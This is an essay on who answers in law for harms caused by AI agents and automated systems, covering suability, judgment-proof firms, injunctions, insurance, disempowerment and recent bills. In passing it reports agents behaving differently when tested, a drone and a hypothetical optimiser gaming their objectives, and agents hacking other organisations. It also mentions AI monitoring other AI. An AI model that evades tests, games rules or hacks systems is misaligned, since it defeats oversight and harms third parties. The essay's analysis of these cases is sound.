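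Anthropic could seek the removal of copies of its leaked code without first proving authorship, because sites usually remove material when they receive a takedown notice. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports more than 8,100 takedown requests, which the company soon narrowed to just under a hundred copies. Meanwhile, a developer rewrote the code in another programming language with the help of OpenAI's Codex and released the result. If machines wrote nearly all of both programs, each side might struggle to show that it owns a copyright the other could infringe.

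Someone who copies a work can't defend the copying just by saying that a machine could have made the work. A federal court in Pennsylvania rejected that argument in a case about a photograph of a dog, according to Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for*.

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) doubt that anyone can reliably separate the human and machine contributions when a system plans its own steps. Where reasonable record-keeping can't separate them, they would treat the two as equivalent and give the copyright to the human who directs the work. They would also hold enterprises responsible for harm in such cases, without an inquiry into who caused what. A firm then couldn't easily claim a system's output while disowning its damage, which is an advantage of the proposal. But the proposal would also give copyright, which can last for most of a century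 or longer, to people who did little more than ask for the work.

A work without copyright isn't necessarily a problem. As the D.C. Circuit observed, a machine doesn't respond to economic incentives, and the public benefits if anyone can copy a picture that would have existed anyway. The loss is more troubling for someone who relied on having copyright. A café that pays a designer $5,000 for an exclusive logo, then learns that a machine drew it, may be unable to use copyright against a rival that copies it. The café then needs a trademark, which doesn't require a human author, or a claim against the designer.

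### Why anyone would want to be sued

A system with no legal person behind it can't own a copyright, enforce a contract or sue someone who cheats it. It also can't be sued, and the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why this is usually a disadvantage. A corporation's "right" to be sued lets it make promises that others can believe. Without it, a company would find it hard to borrow money or buy on credit.

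Suppose a seller can make a machine part for $600 and a buyer values it at $1,000. They agree on a price of $800, payable after delivery.

| What happens | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| They make no deal | $0 | $0 |
| The seller delivers and the buyer pays | $200 | $200 |
| The seller delivers and the buyer doesn't pay | –$600 | $1,000 |

Suppose that if the buyer refuses to pay, a court will make it pay the $800 plus $200 in costs with probability p. Refusing then costs the buyer 1,000p dollars on average, so paying is cheaper if p is above 0.8. If the buyer can't be sued, p is zero. The seller can see that such a buyer has no financial reason to pay, so it doesn't deliver, and the buyer loses the $200 it would have gained from the trade.

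Asking for payment first doesn't solve the problem if the buyer is an ownerless system. A seller who takes the $800 and delivers nothing gains $800 instead of $200, and the system can't sue to get its money back.

When an ownerless system can't sue, other people can lose money. Suppose 50 shops each pay $1,000 in advance to an ownerless translation service, which pays a cloud company $30,000 for a year of computing. The cloud company keeps the money and provides nothing. The service can't sue, and the shops usually can't enforce the cloud contract because they weren't parties to it. They also have nobody to sue for the translations. If a registered company had run the service, it could have recovered the $30,000 and used it to do the work or repay the shops.

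Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc*, points out that a new business has to register a name, an address and someone who can be sued, but an AI agent can start trading without registering any of these. She would require agents to register and the people dealing with them to check the registration. Each agent would then need a named person legally responsible for it, or enough assets of its own to pay if someone sued it directly. A named person could presumably also sue on the agent's behalf, though Hadfield is mainly concerned with people whom agents cheat.

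Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who wrote *How to Count AIs* with a third author, take the argument further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider future AI systems with goals of their own, and compare their relations with humans to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. They argue that if AIs had rights to hold property, make contracts and bring some claims for harm, they could trade with humans repeatedly, and both sides would then have more to lose from a fight. This depends on each side still needing what the other sells, and on courts being able to enforce their orders against a very capable system.

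Deterrence also depends on the agent caring about what it would lose. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, object that legal duties wouldn't by themselves give an agent a reason to keep its promises. That is a serious objection if the duties are meant to deter, but a seller who wants compensation needs only assets that a court can seize, whether or not the agent minds losing them.

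### Reputation, deposits and automatic payment

People often trade without expecting to go to court. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found in 1992 that New York's diamond dealers relied mostly on reputation and their own club's arbitrators. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI agents, which would build up public scores for their past work and could pledge these scores as collateral.

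In the machine-part example, a buyer that doesn't pay gains an extra $800 once and loses $200 on every later trade that sellers refuse. Reputation keeps it honest only if it expects more than four further trades. It also has to be unable to start again under a new name, which is a problem for Xu's scheme because an agent can issue its own identity. Sellers could demand better terms from newcomers, but honest newcomers would then pay for the dishonest ones. A score is also poor collateral, since a lender can sell a defaulting borrower's car but can't sell its bad reputation. (The diamond dealers had courts behind them too, which could enforce their arbitrators' awards.)

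A deposit works even for a single trade. The buyer hands $800 to a third party, who pays the seller on delivery. The buyer needs the money before delivery, and both sides need to be able to trust or sue the third party. Xu would replace that party with a smart contract, which acts as the agreement, the holder of the money and the court. This suits computing tasks whose results a program can check, but somebody still has to inspect physical goods such as tyres.

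Ciliberto and colleagues offer a more ambitious version. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights away and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action meets these conditions. A separate program, the Airlock, checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

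The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but it can't produce a valid proof because the hotel has no rating yet. It then asks for a rating and gets a 5. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it once the agent has proved that the bookings are confirmed and the consulate has granted the visa. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

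When the Airlock can prevent a breach, this is better than a lawsuit, because the agent never sends the passport to a stranger and nobody has to win compensation. The Airlock's guarantees hold even if the agent is malicious, but they depend on assumptions about the software, the services it uses, and any judge the parties have chosen. Here the judge is an AI model that rates the hotels from photographs and reviews, and the contract treats its verdict as true. If a hotel has faked its photographs and scores 8, the agency collects its fee even though the family gets a damp room. Ciliberto and colleagues assign each assumption to someone who answers for it, so the family may still need a court to make that person pay. That can be expensive. In *Quoine*, the parties litigated for almost three years over trades that had gone through automatically.

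### People who never agreed to deal

These substitutes are weakest for people outside the transaction. Suppose the servicer's system confuses two registration numbers and sells the car of a man who has never borrowed money. The dealer's agent deposits the price, the servicer's agent delivers the car, and the program releases the money. The two agents then give each other excellent ratings, even though the man has lost his car.

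The man has no deposit to claim and no way to rate the servicer. An Airlock could have blocked the sale if the contract had required proof that the car's owner was in default, but the servicer and the dealer had little reason to add that condition, which would have slowed their trade to protect someone who wasn't paying for it. The man's own AI assistant could have watched for the sale and objected, but neither of the other agents had agreed to accept its objections.

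Bad publicity might eventually hurt the servicer, but a court can order the dealer to give this car back, so he has a more immediate reason to check who owns the cars he buys.

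## Irreversible losses and defendants who cannot pay

Once a scrapyard has crushed a borrower's car, a court can no longer order the dealer to return it. The court can only award her compensation, and only for losses it can value in money. She may recover the value of the car but not the job she lost because she couldn't drive to work. After a death, such as the suicides linked to Robodebt, the person who suffered the harm can't receive anything.

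Compensation also protects people poorly when many lose out at once. If the servicer wrongly sells 20 cars in an ordinary week, it owes $30,000, which it can easily pay. If it wrongly sells 200,000, its $60 million comes to $300 per borrower, a fifth of what each lost. Borrowers may get even less, because banks that lent to the servicer against its assets usually collect first.

### A firm can lose only what it has

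A firm that can't pay for the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set out the standard model. A firm spends x on care, and the chance of harm, p(x), falls as x rises. If the harm costs L, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But a firm with assets of w can't pay more than w, so under strict liability it minimises x + p(x)·min(L, w), if it cares only about its expected costs. A firm with $30,000 in assets therefore takes the same care to prevent a $100,000 harm as a $30,000 one.

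This version of the model assumes that victims always win. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* proposes separating the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches, from the judgment-proof one, who is caught but can't pay. The car-loan servicer may be both. If q is the chance that a claim succeeds, the servicer minimises x + p(x)q·min(L, w). Here L is $300 million, w is $60 million, and q is 0.41 for one claim on behalf of all the borrowers. If the sales turn out to be wrongful, the servicer expects to pay 0.41 × $60 million, or about $24.6 million, which is 8% of the loss.

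Extra penalties can make up for a low q, as they can with a thief who often escapes, but they can't make up for a low w. If the servicer had the money, damages of about $732 million would make its expected payment equal to the full $300 million loss. But it has only $60 million, so its expected payment is still $24.6 million.

The effect on care can be large. Suppose the chance of a disastrous batch is 10% if no one checks the default flags, and spending x million dollars on checks reduces it to 0.1/(1 + x).

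| Who chooses | Spending on checks | Chance of disaster | Expected loss to borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $4.5 million | 1.8% | $5.5 million |
| The servicer | $0.6 million | 6.4% | $19.1 million |

The servicer saves about $3.9 million on checks and adds about $13.7 million to the borrowers' expected losses. If its assets were below about $24 million, it wouldn't check anything. Shavell proves more generally that a firm with few enough assets takes no care under strict liability.

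He also finds that a negligence rule can work better because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing. Under negligence, the servicer would spend the full $4.5 million if it expected to pay at least $75 million after a disaster, a quarter of the loss. Under strict liability, it would spend that much only if it expected to pay the whole $300 million. Its expected payment of $24.6 million is below both thresholds. This comparison doesn't account for the need for borrowers to prove under negligence that the checks were inadequate, which probably lowers q.

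A firm may have more to lose than its current assets. If the servicer expects years of profit from its licence and reputation, it has a reason to be careful even when a court can't collect more than $60 million. But its owners can deliberately keep w low, for instance by putting the optimiser in a subsidiary that owns very little.

### The value of waiting

Care can also mean waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that anyone who takes an irreversible step loses something easy to overlook, the chance to act on what they would have learned by waiting. This chance is valuable even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks, as long as waiting is likely to reveal something useful.

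Suppose the servicer could check its default flags over the next two weeks, but selling the cars at once would gain it $10 million because prices are falling and storage is expensive. There is a 10% chance that every flag is wrong. If nobody can undo the sales, the expected loss to society from selling at once is 10% of $300 million, or $30 million, so the servicer should wait. But the servicer expects to pay only 10% of $24.6 million, or about $2.5 million, so it sells.

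Now suppose that someone could undo the sales for $50 million by refunding the buyers and returning the cars. The expected cost of a mistake falls to $5 million, which is less than the $10 million gain. Selling at once is now best for society too, even though the flags are no more reliable than before.

However, the servicer has to be made to correct the error, because letting the borrowers sue would cost it less. Once the flags turn out to be wrong, undoing the sales would cost the servicer $50 million, while the lawsuits would cost it $24.6 million on average.

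| If every flag is wrong | Society's expected loss from selling at once | Best for society | Servicer's expected cost | What the servicer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the sales | $30 million | Wait | $2.5 million | Sells |
| A court makes the servicer undo them | $5 million | Sell | $5 million | Sells |
| Nobody makes the servicer undo them | $30 million | Wait | $2.5 million | Sells |

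If a court might not act, selling at once is worthwhile for society only if the chance of a reversal is above 80%. Whether a decision is reversible therefore depends on the legal system as well as the cars. It also depends on time, because each week more of the cars go abroad or to scrapyards.

Waiting can also be risky. When an insurer's system decides whether to pay for a patient's treatment, two weeks of checking may do permanent harm. Under the model, the preferred action is the one that is easier to correct later, which in this case is probably to pay for the treatment and argue about the bill afterwards.

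### Stopping a sale before it happens

If compensation is inadequate, someone can instead seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), someone who wants an injunction before trial must show that she is likely to win and is likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, which roughly means harm that money paid later wouldn't adequately remedy. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

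This test is hard to meet for a borrower who goes to court alone. Her car has a market price and the servicer has $60 million, so the judge may well think that damages would be enough. Damages are inadequate mainly because 199,999 other people will be claiming from the same $60 million, and she may not know about any of them. Some American courts accept that damages are inadequate if the defendant is likely to be insolvent by the time of judgment. English judges, following *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), also consider whether the defendant could afford to pay. In either country, the borrower needs evidence about the scale of the error and the servicer's finances, and the servicer holds most of it.

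She may also have to post a bond. American federal courts normally require one from a person who obtains an injunction before trial, in case the order turns out to be a mistake. Two weeks' delay costs the servicer $10 million here, and no borrower could guarantee that much. Judges sometimes set a much lower bond for people of limited means, but she can't count on it.

Speed is a more basic difficulty. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, sometimes on the day someone asks for it. But an optimiser that sells 200,000 cars in eight hours would sell more than 4,000 in the ten minutes a lawyer might need to explain the problem to a judge. An injunction therefore helps little on the first night unless the law already requires the servicer to notify borrowers before a sale, and they receive that notice.

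An injunction could still prevent a second night of sales, but borrowers who have already lost their cars may be unable to get one. In *City of Los Angeles v Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused an injunction against police chokeholds to a man whom officers had choked, because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again. These borrowers could face the same objection in a federal court. Borrowers who still have their cars would be better placed to sue, though they have less reason to suspect that anything is wrong. A state attorney general might act for both groups.

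#### Orders addressed to machines

Even if the judge grants an injunction, a machine can't directly obey it until someone translates it into computer code, which is often harder than it looks, according to *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019). The paper describes a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, someone switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that the best way to reach the centre from near the edge was to leave the circle.

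An order to the servicer could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a judge forbids it to sell any car whose owner disputes the default, and its engineers write this into the optimiser as a rule. The system is still rewarded for money recovered, so it may learn to sell cars before their owners have had time to dispute anything. An order to stop all sales is much easier to carry out but more expensive, because it also protects borrowers who really have defaulted. Everyone would prefer an order to stop only the wrongful sales, but that would not help the engineers, because the system was already supposed to avoid wrongful sales.

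Systems built on language models have narrowed the gap that Lemley and Casey describe, because an engineer can now give such a system the text of an order. The system may still not obey it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, says that explicitly telling an AI agent to comply with the law improves its compliance in some cases, but that agents often recognise tests and behave differently during them. Kolt also doubts that developers would build in penalties for the agent itself if these cost them business, or that an agent's motives would resemble a person's closely enough for penalties to deter it.

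Courts usually address an injunction to a person or company and punish disobedience as contempt. An injunction can therefore work better than damages against a servicer with no money left. A fine would have little effect, but a director who ignores the order can go to prison. This advantage disappears if nobody controls the system, as with an immutable smart contract, because courts generally don't punish people for failing to do what they can't.

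### Insurance when one error hits everyone

A servicer with $60 million could in principle insure the other $240 million, but Shavell explains why it might not want to. Full cover for one risky batch would cost at least $12.3 million (a 10% chance of error times a 41% chance of a successful claim times $300 million). Without insurance, the servicer would expect to pay about $2.5 million. Four-fifths of the premium would therefore go towards losses that it could otherwise leave with the borrowers. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average costs never buys such a policy, and a risk-averse one buys it only if it has enough assets to protect.

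The insurer has a different problem, which is that the claims may all succeed or fail together. Insurance is cheap when claims are independent, because the insurer can predict the total. If each of the 200,000 borrowers separately had a 4.1% chance of a successful $1,500 claim, the insurer would expect to pay $12.3 million, and 19 times out of 20 the total would be within about $300,000 of that. If all the claims depend on one error, the average is still $12.3 million, but the insurer pays either nothing or $300 million.

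The insurer needs about $288 million on top of the premium to be sure it can pay. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, a one-year policy costs another $23 million, bringing the total premium to about $35 million. A servicer would have little reason to pay that much to avoid an expected cost of $2.5 million.

Insurers spread hurricane risk by covering houses in many places, and they could try to spread this risk by covering many servicers. If 100 servicers made unrelated errors, about four would have a $300 million claim in a typical year, which a large insurer could plan for. But if all 100 had bought the same vendor's model, one flaw could produce $30 billion in claims in a single night. Kolt expects AI agents to be built on a few underlying models, so agents that look different may make the same mistakes. He is mainly concerned with agents that write and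 interpret the law, but the same reasoning applies to agents that sell cars.

Insurance also affects how careful the servicer is. If the insurer can observe the servicer's precautions and adjust the premium, a fully insured firm has good reason to take them. If the insurer can't, cover may make the firm more careless, which is Shavell's main reservation about compulsory insurance in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). An insurer would find it hard to judge how well a model scores loans, but could much more easily check whether the system limits sales per night.

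If the optimiser could sell only 2,000 cars a night and borrowers' complaints stopped it the next morning, the worst first-night loss would be $3 million. The servicer could pay this itself, and an insurer could cover it without a huge reserve. The servicer would also learn from the first night's mistakes before selling most of the cars. But selling 200,000 cars would take 100 nights, so a servicer that expects to pay for only 8% of the harm is unlikely to adopt the limit voluntarily.

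### Could people lose the power to enforce claims?

The remedies described so far depend on courts and governments that still respond when people are harmed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly make these institutions less responsive, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and states serve people at all. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also just by being needed. Companies need workers, who can strike; governments need taxpayers; and armies need soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of this work better and more cheaply, firms and states that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't. Each replacement might be sensible on its own, but in the end institutions would have little reason to care what people wanted.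 Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens.

They also argue that the obvious remedies can make matters worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes, so their economic weakness would make them politically weak too.

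Kulveit and colleagues discuss the legal system only briefly. They suggest that AI systems could come to draft and interpret so much law that people couldn't follow it without a machine's help. Kolt calls this risk "legal disempowerment" and adds that rules might change too quickly for people to know what they are. Neither analysis deals with lawsuits like the borrower's. Under the model above, if the chance of a successful claim fell from 41% to 5%, the servicer would expect to pay $3 million for a $300 million loss, even though the borrower would still have all her current rights.

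A fall of that kind in one industry is a scandal that people can put right. Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions, and a new Australian government set up the royal commission on Robodebt. The worry about gradual disempowerment is that the fall would happen everywhere and that voters and legislators could no longer reverse it. People delegate decisions all the time, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines them as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

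Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls this one of the smarter arguments of its type but is "very far from convinced". It points out that any single person is already almost powerless against everyone else combined, and is safe because everyone else hardly ever acts together. It adds that American and Chinese AI systems are unlikely to collude, so checks and balances should survive. This is a good reply to fears of an AI conspiracy, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose power through competition between separate firms. Individuals are also safe today partly because courts enforce their rights, and whether courts will keep doing so is part of the dispute.

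The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would stop earning wages, but some of them would still own the companies, land and machines, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. Governments could also set a tax of more than 50% on any income that AI systems earned. The post concludes that power is much more likely to end up with a few people than with none, unless the AI systems are working against their owners. Arbel and colleagues similarly defend their proposal for companies run by AI by arguing that governments could tax these companies' assets and that people would keep the vote and the power to regulate.

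These replies make the complete disempowerment of humanity look less likely, but they are less reassuring for the borrower. Owning shares is useful only while somebody enforces the owner's rights, so her income would depend on the same courts and officials whose reliability is in question. And if a few people owned nearly everything and no longer needed anyone else's work, it would help her little that the servicer's owners were human.

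The post also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from AI and much better information than anyone has now. This argument has some merit, but Robodebt ran for more than four years in a country with a free press, working courts and regular elections, and its victims are still waiting for much of their compensation. Such a slow response is tolerable if institutions stay as they are in the meantime, but more worrying if the institutions themselves are deteriorating.

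The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly indirect. Kulveit and colleagues rely on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, and they note that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled while firms still needed many people, much of the argument would fail.

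Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for early signs, including more complex legislation and a growing role for AI in legal processes. Neither is a direct measure of whether people can still enforce their rights, since laws can become more complicated while claims become easier to bring. Measuring how many people with small, valid claims against large organisations get their money, and how long it takes, would be more informative.

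## Rules that name someone who must answer

Legislators and scholars have proposed rules that would make the developer, the deployer, a senior manager, an insurer or even the AI system itself answer for an automated decision. But the borrower whose car the servicer wrongly sold needs all five links of a claim, and most of these rules repair only one or two.

### Banning the excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Neither the servicer nor the vendor that built its model could therefore answer the borrower's claim by saying that the optimiser acted on its own.

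The statute still lets both defendants present "evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability" and evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". The servicer may argue that she would have lost the car anyway, that no reasonable lender could have foreseen this kind of error, or that the vendor was to blame.

The banned argument and the permitted ones can sound very similar. A lawyer may not argue that the servicer escapes liability because the system acted on its own, but she may argue, with much the same evidence, that nobody could have expected the system to behave as it did. Two business groups that opposed the bill, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that it would keep out any evidence about an AI system that bore on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text expressly protects evidence on all three.

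The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with the banned defence. One of the bill's supporters told the committee that it wouldn't make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. For the borrower, making attribution certain would raise her chance of winning from about 41% to 51%, and the average value of her claim from $614 to $768, still far below the $5,000 it would cost her to sue. The statute may do more good before anyone sues, because a company can no longer write to a Californian customer that the system made the decision and expect a lawyer to find that persuasive.

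### Strict liability for the maker

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive restores more of an injured person's claim. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so a person who suffers damage has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts assessing this must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, which makes it harder for a maker to deny responsibility for what a system learned later.

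Suppose an AI-controlled home heating system overheats the boiler, and the fire destroys €30,000 of a family's furniture. If the family shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the system obviously malfunctioned in normal use or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the fire if such defects typically cause fires.

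If the technology is so complex that the family faces excessive difficulty in proving its case even with the maker's records, the family has to show only that a defect, or the link between the defect and the fire, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Such rules would have helped the subpostmasters whom Horizon's errors ruined.

The directive also helps the family find a defendant. If the maker is outside the EU, the family can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, from the company that stored and shipped the product. If several companies are liable, each is liable for the whole loss, and none can use a contract to limit what it owes the family.

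A maker can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law has removed this defence. Makers of learning systems will probably use it often. Courts will then have to decide whether anyone could have found the defect, which for a large model may depend on how much testing was possible.

The borrower would gain little from the directive even if she lived in Europe. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so if the heating company also sold an AI bookkeeper that paid €30,000 of the family's money to the wrong person, the family could not recover the money under the directive. Nor would it cover a false debt like those under Robodebt. A wrongful sale usually leaves the car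 undamaged, so a court would probably treat the borrower's loss as purely financial too and reject her claim under the directive.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with such losses. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. It would have applied to whatever kinds of loss each country's law already compensated. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Someone who loses only money therefore depends on national law, which varies across the EU's 27 members.

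American law on AI products is less settled. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward, according to Dickinson Wright. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring such claims (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A House Democrat has drafted a bill with a similar aim (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). But American courts usually refuse product liability claims for purely financial loss, so calling the optimiser a product might not help the borrower.

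### Dividing the bill between developer and deployer

If a court finds both the servicer and its vendor at fault, it still has to decide how much of the $300 million each must pay. A law Colorado passed in 2026 to replace its earlier AI Act divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. Nguyen and colleagues explain in their mock-juror study that the rule applies to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law where an automated system materially influenced an important decision. It wouldn't cover the borrower unless she claimed that the system had discriminated against her.

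Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full damages from either company. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $99,000 from a defendant who is also 1% at fault, because the defendant with 98% of the fault has much less money.

Vicarious liability would make the deployer answer for the system as an employer answers for its staff. Software owes no duties and so can't commit a wrong, so a court would need to ask whether the act would have been wrongful if a person had done it. Employers can escape liability when an employee acts for purely personal reasons. Arbel and colleagues cite a Californian case in which a hospital wasn't vicariously liable for a sexual assault by an employee. A deployer might argue by analogy that its system had been pursuing goals of its own, which is close to the argument that AB 316 now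 bans.

Suppose the servicer has 70% of the fault and $60 million, while the vendor has 30% of the fault and $500 million.

| Rule | Servicer pays | Vendor pays | Borrowers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer answers for the system | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |
| Each company owes its own share | $60 million | $90 million | $150 million |
| Either company can owe everything | $60 million | $240 million | $300 million |

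A division like Colorado's is fair between the two companies, but it makes the borrowers bear the loss if the servicer is insolvent. Joint liability moves that risk to the vendor, which pays $150 million more than its share and can't get it back. This seems harsh, but the vendor chose to sell to a company with $60 million in assets and could have asked for proof of insurance or charged more. The borrowers had no say in which model the servicer bought.

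Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a developer and a deployer are usually corporations, which can agree in advance how to share their losses. That is a reason to pay the victim first and let the companies divide the loss afterwards. But the stronger company often writes the agreement. If a garage deploys one of Meta's agents, the contract may require the garage to pay the full amount.

Joint liability would also make vendors wary of small customers. Start-ups with little money might have to buy insurance before anyone would sell them a model, and some would give up. Many American states have restricted joint liability because they thought it unfair to make a company with a small share of the fault pay for everyone else.

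### A federal bill on hacking

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after several laboratories' agents had broken into other organisations' computers. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its main provisions:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent which recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
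- A developer would be civilly and criminally liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.
- The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting such offences.

Under the present statute, the difficult question is what OpenAI meant its agents to do. The bill would largely replace it with whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, a kind of question courts are used to deciding.

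Courts may find "recklessly" harder to apply. In MeriTalk's summary, it describes how the agent causes the damage, but no court has worked out what it means for software to be reckless. In the newspaper article announcing his plans, Hawley wrote that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His version is much easier to apply because a court can examine what a user knew and which risks she ignored.

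The bill is also milder than Hawley's speeches. He has argued that "if you break it, you pay for it", and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes him as pushing for strict liability. But under the bill, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, even if its agent shut down a hospital. At the hearing Krishnan covers, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified that agents often work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A court might have to decide whether that counts as a reasonable safeguard.

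The bill is not law. Graham (2026) reports its introduction in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, and Dickinson Wright still wrote "if it passes" on 9 November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the senators will have to reintroduce this one if it doesn't pass by early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for bipartisan AI laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

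Even if the bill passes, it will apply only to hacking. It would help a company that an agent had hacked, but not someone whose car an optimiser had sold.

### Naming a manager

Murphy says the bill would make the heads of large AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has already sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. British financial regulation provides the best evidence on what happens when the law names individuals in advance.

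After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The response was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators must approve appointments to the most senior roles. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and larger firms also keep a map of how these fit together. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had originally legislated to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped that rule before regulators could use it.

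TSB, a British bank, is the case most like the car loans. In April 2018 it moved about five million customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers then couldn't reach their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In April 2023 one of them also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, largely because he had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly. The manager who bought the servicer's model had the same excuse, that she had relied on the vendor's expertise, but it failed for Abarca because his job included checking the supplier.

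But the penalty came five years after the failure and was small for a bank executive. TSB, not Abarca, compensated the customers. Regulators have fined few senior managers for failures in the areas they ran, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of a fine deters them. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, a large majority of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, although they had an incentive to tell their regulator so. The government has since proposed cutting the regime's paperwork.

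The regime's main advantage is probably that it names people before anything goes wrong. Investigators spent years working out what each Robodebt official knew. A statement of responsibilities would have shown from the start who had to ask whether income averaging was lawful, and that person couldn't easily have assumed someone else was asking. For the same reason, a lender should name someone with the power to stop a night's sales.

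### Registration as a condition of trading

These rules work only if the claimant can find a company. When a system has nobody behind it, or nobody traceable, the usual proposal, which Hadfield makes, is to require a responsible person before the system may trade. Blycha and colleagues have published a detailed design for a registry that would link every AI system to at least one identified legal person. Software would check each action against the system's legal authority as it acts, and companies would deal only with registered agents.

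A bill by Senator Mark Warner contains a more limited version. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that he introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a register of companies that supply AI agents. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that people could use these suppliers to establish who owns an agent. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) adds, in a summary of the June draft, that an agent would have to keep real-time records of what it did for its user and couldn't hand its authority to another agent without the user's express consent. The commission could remove suppliers from the register if they repeatedly broke the rules.

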